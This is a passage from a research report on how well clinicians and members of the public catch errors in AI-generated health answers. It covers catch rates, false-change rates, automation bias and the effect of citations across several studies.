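The mix of errors in a test also affects the measured catch rate. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers rather than people. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven missed errors were all omissions, so the combined catch rate would have been 100% if the test had left omissions out. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and it is unknown how closely the planted errors resemble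 those in real papers.

Seeded tests usually contain many more errors than ordinary work, which may keep checkers more alert. Because the researchers chose p, the error rate that remains after checking in such a test doesn't show what would remain in ordinary work. To estimate that, they have to combine the measured c and f with the system's real error rate. One compromise is to collect real errors from the system and mix them with correct answers at a higher rate than usual.

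In a before-and-after design, each person answers a question alone, then sees the system's answer and can revise their own. Chanda and colleagues had 46 dermatology physicians, including three residents, do this for 16 questions each, with CORA's answers generated by Llama 4 Scout. Of the 736 decisions, the physicians changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, while 498 stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Comparing each physician's answers before and after keeps differences in skill between physicians from distorting the result.

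There is little sign here that a second look at a question would help even without AI. The published counts imply that in 44 decisions the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, and the physicians corrected none of them.

A bigger problem is that people rarely work this way. A checker normally reads the system's answer without first committing to their own, and may then be less likely to notice that it is wrong. The physicians also had to judge whether each cited source supported the answer, so they probably read the sources more closely than a busy clinician would. Both features could make checking look more effective than it is in practice.

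Chanda and colleagues report two rates that are easy to confuse with the catch rate. Relative AI reliance is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when it was right and their own was wrong. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong. Neither rate includes the 44 decisions in which both were wrong. A catch rate has to count these because those errors would also reach the reader.

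The most direct test is to randomly assign answers to be checked or left unchecked before they go out, then compare how many in each group are wrong. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before checking, and the result reflects both the errors that checkers remove and the ones they add.

Such a trial has to be very large when errors are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

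n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A test would need about 14,000 answers in each group to detect the illustrative fall in the error rate from 5% to 4.3%. Researchers can reduce this to about 4,000 answers in total by grading each answer before and after the human check and comparing the pairs with McNemar's test.

If the same clinicians work in both groups, they can carry habits from one to the other. Researchers can assign whole clinics to each group instead, but answers from the same clinic tend to resemble one another, so the test would need even more answers.

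The timing of a trial can also affect its result. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) tested the reverse arrangement, an AI tool that checked clinicians, at clinics run by the company Penda. Visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than visits without it. After Penda improved the tool and began actively deploying it, the share of visits that ended with a red response from the tool fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% in the comparison group. A trial that ended before those changes could have found a smaller benefit.

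### The person, the system and both together

A full test measures the error rates of the person alone, the system alone, and the system with a human checker. A hospital deciding whether to introduce a system needs to know whether its staff make fewer errors with it than without it. A hospital that already uses the system and is deciding whether to require a check needs to know whether checked answers contain fewer errors than unchecked ones.

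Many studies compare people using the system only with people working alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the system is more accurate than the person, people can improve by always accepting its advice, without checking it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance (g = −0.54). When the person was better alone, the combination did better than either (g = 0.46).

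Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, shown here with the two medical studies that allow all three comparisons:

| Task | Person alone | System alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Cabrera and colleagues) | 55% | 73% | 69% |
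| Identifying birds (Cabrera and colleagues) | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Reviewing prescriptions (Liu and colleagues) | 82.6% | 93.0% | 97.2% |

The published counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. CORA made the physicians more accurate, but they would have been more accurate still if they had accepted all its answers. The pharmacists in the study by Liu and colleagues did better than their system, mostly by dismissing its false alarms.

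This doesn't mean a clinic should use CORA without physicians, because the questions came from existing benchmarks, which the model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions based on newer case reports, CORA with a Llama 4 model answered only 62.2% correctly, though the change of format may explain part of that drop.

Comparing the system with a person working alone also helps researchers interpret omissions. Auditors found six omissions in the Y-KNOT-EDN drafts, but 21 of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases lacked the same item. Without that comparison, a reader might blame the system for omissions that physicians usually make too.

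Researchers should also report results separately for right and wrong system answers, because an average can hide a check that fails when the system is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which was not about health, participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance.

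The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined may underestimate what checkers could learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports that most of them lacked features that help people learn, such as telling participants whether their decisions were right. Studies that gave such feedback had somewhat better results, although the evidence is tentative. A single session can't test whether a clinician who checks the same system for months, and hears about the errors that got through, would learn where it tends to go wrong.

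## What happens when clinicians check the answers

Clinicians who use an AI system usually make fewer errors than clinicians who work alone. But when the system is wrong, they often fail to correct it. In the one study here that tested answers citing retrieved sources, physicians corrected about a third of the wrong answers. The rest of the evidence comes from drafted messages, discharge notes and diagnostic advice.

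### Physicians checking cited answers

Chanda and colleagues registered their plan for the CORA study on 6 June 2026, before collecting data. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. The questions were multiple-choice, and CORA cited at most five passages for each. Before revising an answer, the physician marked each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's choice. Nobody had told the physicians that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

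The 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of these physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. The gain was similar at every level of experience.

CORA alone was still more accurate than the physicians who used it. Chanda and colleagues do not report the following breakdown or the rates calculated from it, but both follow from the counts they published:

| | CORA was right (644 decisions) | CORA was wrong (92 decisions) |
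|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 467 stayed right, 6 became wrong | 31 stayed right, 17 became wrong |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 110 became right, 61 stayed wrong | 44 stayed wrong |

If each final choice counts as a check on CORA's answer, the physicians corrected 31 of the 92 wrong answers, a catch rate of 34%. The 95% interval is about 25% to 44%, and somewhat wider after allowing for repeated physicians and questions. The physicians also chose a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, a false-change rate of 10%.

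With those two rates, a check lowers errors only if the system is wrong more than about 24% of the time. CORA was wrong in 12.5% of the decisions. On open-ended questions about recent case reports, CORA with a Llama 4 model was wrong 37.8% of the time, and the same check would reduce that to about 32%. But case reports tend to describe unusual patients, so physicians might catch fewer errors there.

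The 10% false-change rate probably overstates the harm an ordinary reviewer would do. In 61 of the 67 decisions, the physician had already picked a wrong answer before seeing CORA's and didn't switch to the right one. In the other six, the physician abandoned a right answer that CORA had also given. Someone who reviews a finished answer has no earlier choice to defend, and might well have accepted most of those 61. If reviewers had accepted all 61, the false-change rate would be about 1%, and checking would reduce errors for any system that is wrong more than about 3% of the time.

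An ordinary reviewer might also catch fewer errors. All 31 catches came from physicians who had chosen the right answer before seeing CORA's, so the check worked only on errors that the physician would have avoided without CORA. Even if no physician had switched to a wrong answer, the catch rate would have been 48 out of 92, or 52%.

The 61 decisions in which physicians kept a wrong answer fit what Medical Economics, a trade magazine for physicians, calls algorithm aversion. People often override a program's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate than they are, and highly trained experts do so the most. The magazine also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone.

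### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The physicians' decisions were closely related to how they had rated the citations. The table covers the decisions in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
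| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they saw some support, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians did not reliably distinguish passages that established the answer from passages that were only about the right disease and drug. In the ibuprofen example, a doctor who remembers the 20-week limit might still accept "week 30" from a system that cites a passage about NSAIDs in late pregnancy.

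This is an association in 48 decisions, and it has other possible explanations. The researchers didn't randomly assign which answers would appear to have support. A physician who was already unsure might read an ambiguous passage generously and also be readier to switch. Physicians were told to judge support separately from whether CORA was right, but they had already seen its answer, and they often disagreed about the same passage. A few passages may also have correctly supported CORA's answer, if the guideline was newer than the exam question. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 17% to 53% for decisions with apparent support and 79% to 100% for those without.

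The citations themselves may have influenced the physicians. Chanda and colleagues point to a radiology experiment with heatmaps, which colour the part of an image that a program relied on. The heatmaps made radiologists defer faster to the program, whether its diagnosis was right or wrong. But no group in the CORA study saw the answers without citations, so the study can't show whether the citations made the physicians more or less accurate overall. To test this, Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that pairs both right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that only match the subject, passages that contradict them, or no passages.

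Even so, the ratings helped identify wrong answers. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. When at least two of them saw support, CORA was right 92.9% of the time (11 wrong answers among 154 questions). Otherwise, it was right 65.8% of the time (13 wrong among 38). A clinic that set aside every answer without apparent support would set aside a fifth of the answers and catch 13 of the 24 wrong ones, or 54%, but the other 11 would go out with apparent support. The clinic would also need three physicians to read every set of citations, and someone would still have to find the right answer to each question set aside.

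Some features of the study made checking easier than it would be in a clinic. The right answer was always among the options on the screen, so a physician who doubted CORA didn't have to write a better one. A multiple-choice answer also can't leave out a warning. Software had highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage. The researchers also drew questions only from the 45.5% of the original set for which CORA had rated its evidence sufficient.

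Hiding the names of the guidelines and textbooks probably made checking harder. The researchers wanted the physicians to rate the text rather than the reputation of its source, but a physician who can't see where a passage comes from can't easily tell whether it is out of date.

### Errors in drafted messages and notes

Reviewing a draft before sending it is closer to what most hospitals mean by a human check.

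In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors deliberately placed in AI-drafted replies to patients. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. The physicians missed about two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one corrected all four.

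Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a medicine's name. Another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and five noticed the error in the child's case.

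Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each erroneous draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted those messages as checked.

The review may still have done more good than harm. If the physicians corrected a third of the four wrong drafts, each physician removed 1.3 errors on average. They would have had to introduce errors into about one in ten of the 14 correct drafts to cancel that out. Neither account reports how often they made a correct draft worse.

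Physicians might catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary use if errors are rarer there than in the simulation. Although 22% of the simulation's drafts contained errors, Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. Three-quarters of the physicians said afterwards that the drafts were safe to use.

Neither account names the model or mentions retrieval or citations. Still, an outdated document could produce the vaccination error in a retrieval-grounded answer.

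The physicians in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* did much better with the one invented detail in their drafts, the splint and dressing, which five of the six removed. Y-KNOT-EDN, the system that wrote the drafts, uses a version of Llama 3 with extra medical training. It works from selected parts of the patient's record and doesn't cite outside documents.

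| Study | System | Did it retrieve and cite documents? | Errors put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | CORA with Llama 4 Scout | Yes | 31 of 92 (34%) |
| Biro and colleagues | Drafted replies to patients, model not named | Not reported | About a third |
| Discharge notes | Y-KNOT-EDN, based on Llama 3 | It used the patient's record, without citations | 5 of 6 (83%) |

Much of the difference may come from what the checkers already knew. The six emergency physicians had written notes by hand for the same 50 patients in an earlier session, with only an hour's break between the two, so they had good reason to know that the splint wasn't part of the patient's treatment. Speech recognition offers a similar advantage, because checkers can often compare a transcript with a recording. Human review reduced clinically significant errors by 88% in the speech-recognition notes covered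 by *For the record*. But the CORA researchers told physicians not to consult anything beyond the cited passages.

Lack of knowledge can't explain all the misses, however. At least 13 of 20 primary care physicians missed the typing mistake, though they presumably know how to spell the medicines they prescribe. Some of these errors probably got through because nobody read the draft closely. Omissions are harder to catch, even for a careful reader. *For the record* notes that finding one means recognising what is absent, which may be why so few physicians noticed that the advice about the child left out the dangerous possibility.

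The discharge study also gives a reason to measure the effect of reviewers' edits. Three other emergency physicians scored the drafts before and after editing, without knowing which had been edited. On a five-point scale, editing made the notes more concise (from 3.98 to 4.23) but slightly less complete (from 4.34 to 4.23) and slightly less correct (from 4.45 to 4.38). This is weak evidence that editing made the notes less correct, because the scorers agreed poorly on correctness and saw each unedited draft six times. When the researchers counted only the first scoring of each case, the differences in completeness and correctness were no longer significant.

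The study didn't count any errors the physicians introduced. They removed the invented procedure from five notes, so five new errors of the same severity among the other 294 would have cancelled the benefit.

### Deliberately wrong diagnostic advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny. Training clinicians in how language models fail is an obvious way to try to reduce it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

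Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Physicians could use conventional resources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, but did not have to open the recommendations. One group received the recommendations unaltered. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

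Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the second group received sound recommendations on three of the six cases. If its physicians did as well on those three as the other group did, their first choice was right about 62% of the time on the three cases with errors. That is well above the 34% catch rate in the CORA study, but some physicians never consulted the advice, and the cases may have been easier.

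The trial can't show how much of the difference is automation bias, because every physician had access to AI advice. Some would have misdiagnosed the three cases without help, and right advice would have corrected their mistakes, so the difference combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two. The CORA study avoids this problem by recording each physician's own answer first, and 17 of its 48 physicians' right answers became wrong after they saw wrong advice. The ChatGPT trial also can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group.

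Chanda and colleagues report that ChatGPT's recommendations cited no evidence, so physicians who wanted to compare its claims with a source would have had to find one themselves.

An older style of experiment, using mammograms, had a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The researchers prepared a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

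| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This comparison also lacks ratings made without any suggestion. But if the whole drop came from losing good advice, inexperienced radiologists working alone would rate only about one mammogram in five correctly, which seems unlikely. Experienced radiologists were also affected, but less. In the discharge study, too, the physician who left in the invented splint was the least experienced of the six, although one person is very little evidence.

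The radiologists rated images, without a language model or any documents. The result shows how much a suggestion can influence a trained reader, but it is weak evidence of how often clinicians would catch an error in a written answer with citations.

### Who answers first

The CORA physicians always answered before they saw the system's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that order helps. In the trial, 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The AI was GPT-4 with long custom instructions, and the paper describes no search of medical documents.

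In one group, 27 physicians saw GPT-4's suggestions for diagnoses and next steps before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources, then gave GPT-4 their answers and read its analysis. For both groups, GPT-4 also compared its opinion with the physician's, listing points for and against each diagnosis, and the physicians could ask it further questions.

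Physicians scored 75% on average with conventional resources, 82% when GPT-4 gave the second opinion and 85% when it gave the first. GPT-4 alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of either group that used it. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw GPT-4's answer first scored 8.9 points higher.

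This doesn't necessarily count against asking physicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, because GPT-4 scored well by itself and a physician who simply followed it would have too. An order that makes physicians agree with the AI more often could raise their average score while lowering the share of its errors they catch. Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors or report separate results for the cases that GPT-4 got wrong, so the trial can't show whether that happened.

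In the trial, a second opinion sometimes made a physician's answer worse. When physicians answered first and then read GPT-4's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

GPT-4 was also more likely to repeat the physician's diagnoses when the physician went first. In a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician went first, compared with 3% where GPT-4 did. Everett and colleagues describe this as the AI anchoring on the clinician's input. A physician who takes such agreement as independent confirmation may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

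CORA didn't receive the physicians' answers, so it couldn't repeat them in this way. A retrieval-based system could still have a similar problem if a clinician includes a suspected answer in the question, because the search may favour passages that mention that answer.

### How much clinicians check in practice

Every physician in these experiments knew that the task included reviewing the AI's output. In ordinary work, some output gets no careful review. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital between January and March 2026. Of the 126 respondents, 56 used generative AI at least once a week for clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. Nearly nine in ten of these regular users used ChatGPT. The survey didn't record which versions they used, and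 it covered drafting documents, not answers with citations.

On average, the regular users said they checked 70.3% of the outputs line by line before adding them to the record (95% interval 65.6% to 75.0%). The true figure might be lower, because people tend to overstate how often they do what their profession expects. The average also counts every user equally, however many outputs they handle. If the heaviest users check a smaller share than their colleagues, the share of all outputs checked line by line is below 70%.

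Users who trusted the tools more reported checking less (correlation −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1). Trust may lead people to check less, but people who check less also notice fewer errors and so have less reason to lose trust.

Of the 56 regular users, 36 (64%) had noticed at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if it had reached the record. Others may have encountered such errors without noticing them.

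A catch rate measured in an experiment has to be reduced to account for outputs that nobody reads closely. If clinicians check 70% of outputs and correct a third of the errors in those, they correct about 23% of all errors, assuming errors are equally common in the outputs they skip. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 outputs would contain 50 errors. Clinicians would correct about 12 and leave about 38, not counting any errors they add.

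## What happens when members of the public check the answers

A clinician who reviews an AI answer has medical training and knows that finding mistakes is part of the job. The woman in week 26 of pregnancy who asks about ibuprofen has neither advantage. If the answer wrongly gives week 30 as the limit for taking it, she has to open the cited page, notice that it gives a different week, and believe the page over the answer. No study in this report follows members of the public through all three steps with cited health answers. The evidence for each step comes from separate studies, many about other subjects.

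### Whether people open the sources

The best record of ordinary behaviour comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which uses browsing data shared by 900 US adults. The data cover nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When an AI summary appeared, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits, according to Pew, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one.

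The Decoder's headline reports the 1% as a share of users, but Pew counted visits. Someone who saw 50 summaries in a month, with a 1% chance of clicking a link in each, would have about a 40% chance of clicking at least once. The figure also covers searches of every kind, and people may check answers about their health more carefully. Some of those who clicked an ordinary result may also have been checking the summary, but in at least 91% of visits people clicked neither an ordinary result nor a link in the summary.

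Experiments record more checking, partly because they count it differently. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a website ten questions on any subject, which it answered using GPT-4 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Some participants saw answers with one or five numbered citations. The researchers counted it as a check when a participant moved the mouse over a number, which displayed the address of the cited page. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, just under 10%. The address doesn't show what the page says, so the share of answers for which anyone read a source was probably much lower.

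Participants in another experiment opened sources for a far higher share of responses, but their task was very different from a health search. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?* (a different team from the one that tested chatbots on mpox), gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds, a smart lock or an apartment. Language models had written the responses in advance, using real pages from shops, hotels and listing sites. The half who first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences opened sources for 37% of responses, compared with 46% for the other half, a difference that could be due to chance.

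Participants in that experiment left the sources closed for more than half of the responses, although several features of the experiment encouraged checking. Every paragraph had its own button for sources, and the researchers had told participants to compare each response with a list of requirements. Of the 180 participants, 143 also said they always or often compared options and checked details when they used AI in daily life.

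Two surveys found less checking than those participants claimed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI content, and a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. All three figures are self-reported, and people probably mean different things by "checking".

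Many people may not open the cited sources because they already trust the answer. Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults about several subjects in December 2025 for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). On five of these subjects, including health, between 63% and 70% said they trusted information from chatbots at least somewhat. Respondents still trusted experts and online search more on most subjects.

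### Whether people can judge the support

Opening a source helps only if the reader notices when it disagrees with the answer. Before their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran a pilot in which 21 people evaluated, among other things, a response that contradicted its source. Only one person (5%, 95% interval about 1% to 23%) identified the error. Six identified a different error, a recommendation that broke one of the stated requirements. Because so few people found the factual error, the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment. The pilot results don't show whether the others opened the source and missed the conflict or never opened it.

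Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, showed people the evidence on screen, so they didn't have to open any sources. They asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a collection of statements that people had written, using facts from Wikipedia, to fool others. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and wrote a short explanation with a verdict. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

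The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claim, and the others saw passages, explanations or both. In the group that saw both, the explanation cited the passages. The last group saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

| What participants saw with the claim | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
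|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| The explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and the passages | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

The group with both the explanation and the passages saw something close to a retrieval-grounded answer with its sources open beside it. When the explanation was wrong, they did worse than if they had guessed at random. They did somewhat better than people who saw only the explanation, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance. They don't seem to have skipped the passages, because they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, compared with 1.0 minute for people who had only the explanation.

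Every claim was either true or false, so participants who rejected a wrong verdict ended up with the right one. In the table, this group therefore has a catch rate of 43% and a false-change rate of 13%. By the break-even formula, checking at these rates lowers errors only if the system is wrong more than about 23% of the time. GPT-3.5 was wrong 22% of the time, so these participants would have done about as well by accepting every verdict. The physicians who used CORA had a similar break-even point, about 24%.

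Participants' own accounts suggest that people given both the passages and an explanation mostly relied on the passages when they overcame a wrong explanation (63.5% of cases). They seem to have rejected correct explanations most often because they misread the evidence (38.1%).

One false claim was that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant found only a couple of tours in the passages and nothing about eleven, but still judged the claim true. The explanation had correctly stated that the evidence didn't support the claim.

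### Whether checking changes what people believe

Citations can affect how much people believe an answer even if nobody opens them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers without citations averaged 7.73, those with one citation 8.10 and those with five 8.17. The software found the citations by searching Google after GPT-4 had written the answer.

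For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the researchers replaced the links with random ones from other participants' questions. They report that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this less clearly than the abstract suggests. In their statistical model, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the 0.13 gain could easily be due to chance.

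The experiment's design gives a better reason to believe the claim. A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until someone moved the mouse over it, so both should have had the same effect on trust in the nine answers in ten that nobody checked. The checked answers could explain the whole gap only if trust in them had fallen by about 2.7 points, but those with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers. The rest of the gap may come from differences between the people in the two groups.

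Participants who checked a citation tended to trust that answer less. Finding a poor source may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer. The researchers found no significant drop in ratings for answers that followed exposure to irrelevant links, although a drop would be expected if that exposure had made people more sceptical. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of 187 chatbot users likewise said that encountering false output had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss.

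Suspicion alone also seems to have little effect on what people do. At the end of their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained the planted errors and asked participants whether they had noticed them. People who said they had only suspected a problem accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). People who said they had identified the specific error still accepted the paragraph 24% of the time, though some of them may have recognized the error only after the researchers explained it.

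When an answer has no sources, readers have to judge it by what they know and how it reads. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied these judgments in three experiments with 300 people, reported in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024). *NEJM AI* published the work in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. The researchers had GPT-3, a much older model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients, without citations. Four physicians rated the answers' accuracy, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

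In the second experiment, 96 people each judged ten answers without knowing who had written them:

| Answer | Judged valid | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.68 |

People were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the others, with no statistically significant differences. An answer counted as low accuracy even if three of the four physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate, so this result doesn't mean that the public accepts 87% of false medical answers.

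Those physicians also knew that a model had written the answers. When six other physicians rated answers from GPT-3 and from doctors without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Some of the answers labeled low-accuracy may therefore have been more accurate than their ratings. The participants also only imagined being the patient, and someone with the symptoms might read more carefully.

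### Correct answers that people misunderstand

People can find errors in an answer by checking its sources, but they can also misunderstand a correct answer. Doctors usually count the weeks of pregnancy from the last period. A woman who counts from conception may think she is in week 19 when she is in week 21, and conclude that the 20-week limit on ibuprofen doesn't apply to her yet. If she opens the FDA page, she will find the same limit and be reassured.

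*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, suggests that users' conclusions can fall far short of a model's medical knowledge. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, or whatever source they would normally use.

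| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using the models did no better on either measure than people using their normal sources.

When the models worked alone, they received the full scenario, but participants decided for themselves what to type and often left out relevant details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in well over half of the conversations, which means many participants saw one and didn't include it in their final answer. The models also suggested wrong conditions alongside right ones, and participants had to choose between them.

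Checking sources can't reveal a symptom that the user forgot to mention. It may not expose a wrong diagnosis either, because a page about migraine can support everything an answer says about migraine even if the person has a brain bleed. Bean and colleagues did not set out to test citations, so their trial doesn't show how much reading sources would have helped.

In the main experiment by Zheng and colleagues, advice could likewise be unsuitable even when its sources were accurate. A planted error might be recommending a smart lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the participant needed it within one. The response gave the correct delivery time, so participants could find the error only by comparing the response with their own requirements, not by opening the source. They accepted 39% of the faulty responses unchanged, and 52% if the assistant had first asked them clarifying questions.

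Health chatbots may ask such questions too. A woman who has just described her back pain in detail may assume that the advice also accounts for the low-dose aspirin her doctor prescribed.

### When reading the sources helps

The experiment by Si and colleagues also provides the best evidence in this report that untrained people can benefit from sources. The claims were statements that people had written to be misleading. Across all of them, participants who saw each claim with only the passages were right 73% of the time, compared with 59% for those who saw the claim alone.

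People who saw only the explanation were right 74% of the time, so on average reading the passages helped no more than reading the explanation. Si and colleagues still recommend the passages when the stakes are high, because people who read them were less likely to accept the model's wrong answers. Compared with people who read the explanation, those who read the passages were 19 points more accurate when GPT-3.5 was wrong and 8 points less accurate when it was right. On accuracy alone, the passages are the better choice only if the model is wrong more than about 30% of the time (8 / (8 + 19)). The case for the passages is stronger in health, where following dangerous advice can do far more harm than doubting good advice.

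Zheng and colleagues report that an experiment by Kim and colleagues (not the team that studied medical retrieval stage by stage) found that sources helped people reject incorrect answers from language models. Explanations made people rely on the answers more. Both sources and explanations made people less willing to ask follow-up questions, which could matter when the answer is incomplete.

The benefit probably depends on what the reader already knows. In the fact-checking experiment, a common reason for accepting a wrong explanation was having no prior knowledge of the subject. The physicians who used CORA and already had the right answer almost always kept it when they saw no support for a wrong one. A patient with a long-standing illness who knows her usual dose may be in a similar position when an answer gives a different one. None of these experiments compared people with more and less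 medical knowledge, so this is a guess.

The overall effect also depends on how often people open the sources. Suppose that reading the passages beside an answer raises the share of wrong answers people reject from 35% to 43%, as in the fact-checking experiment. The overall share would rise by less than 4 percentage points if people opened the sources for 46% of answers, and by less than 0.1 points if they opened them for 1%. The gain would be larger if people mostly opened sources for wrong answers, but the woman has little reason to check a fluent answer that gives week 30 and links to an official page.

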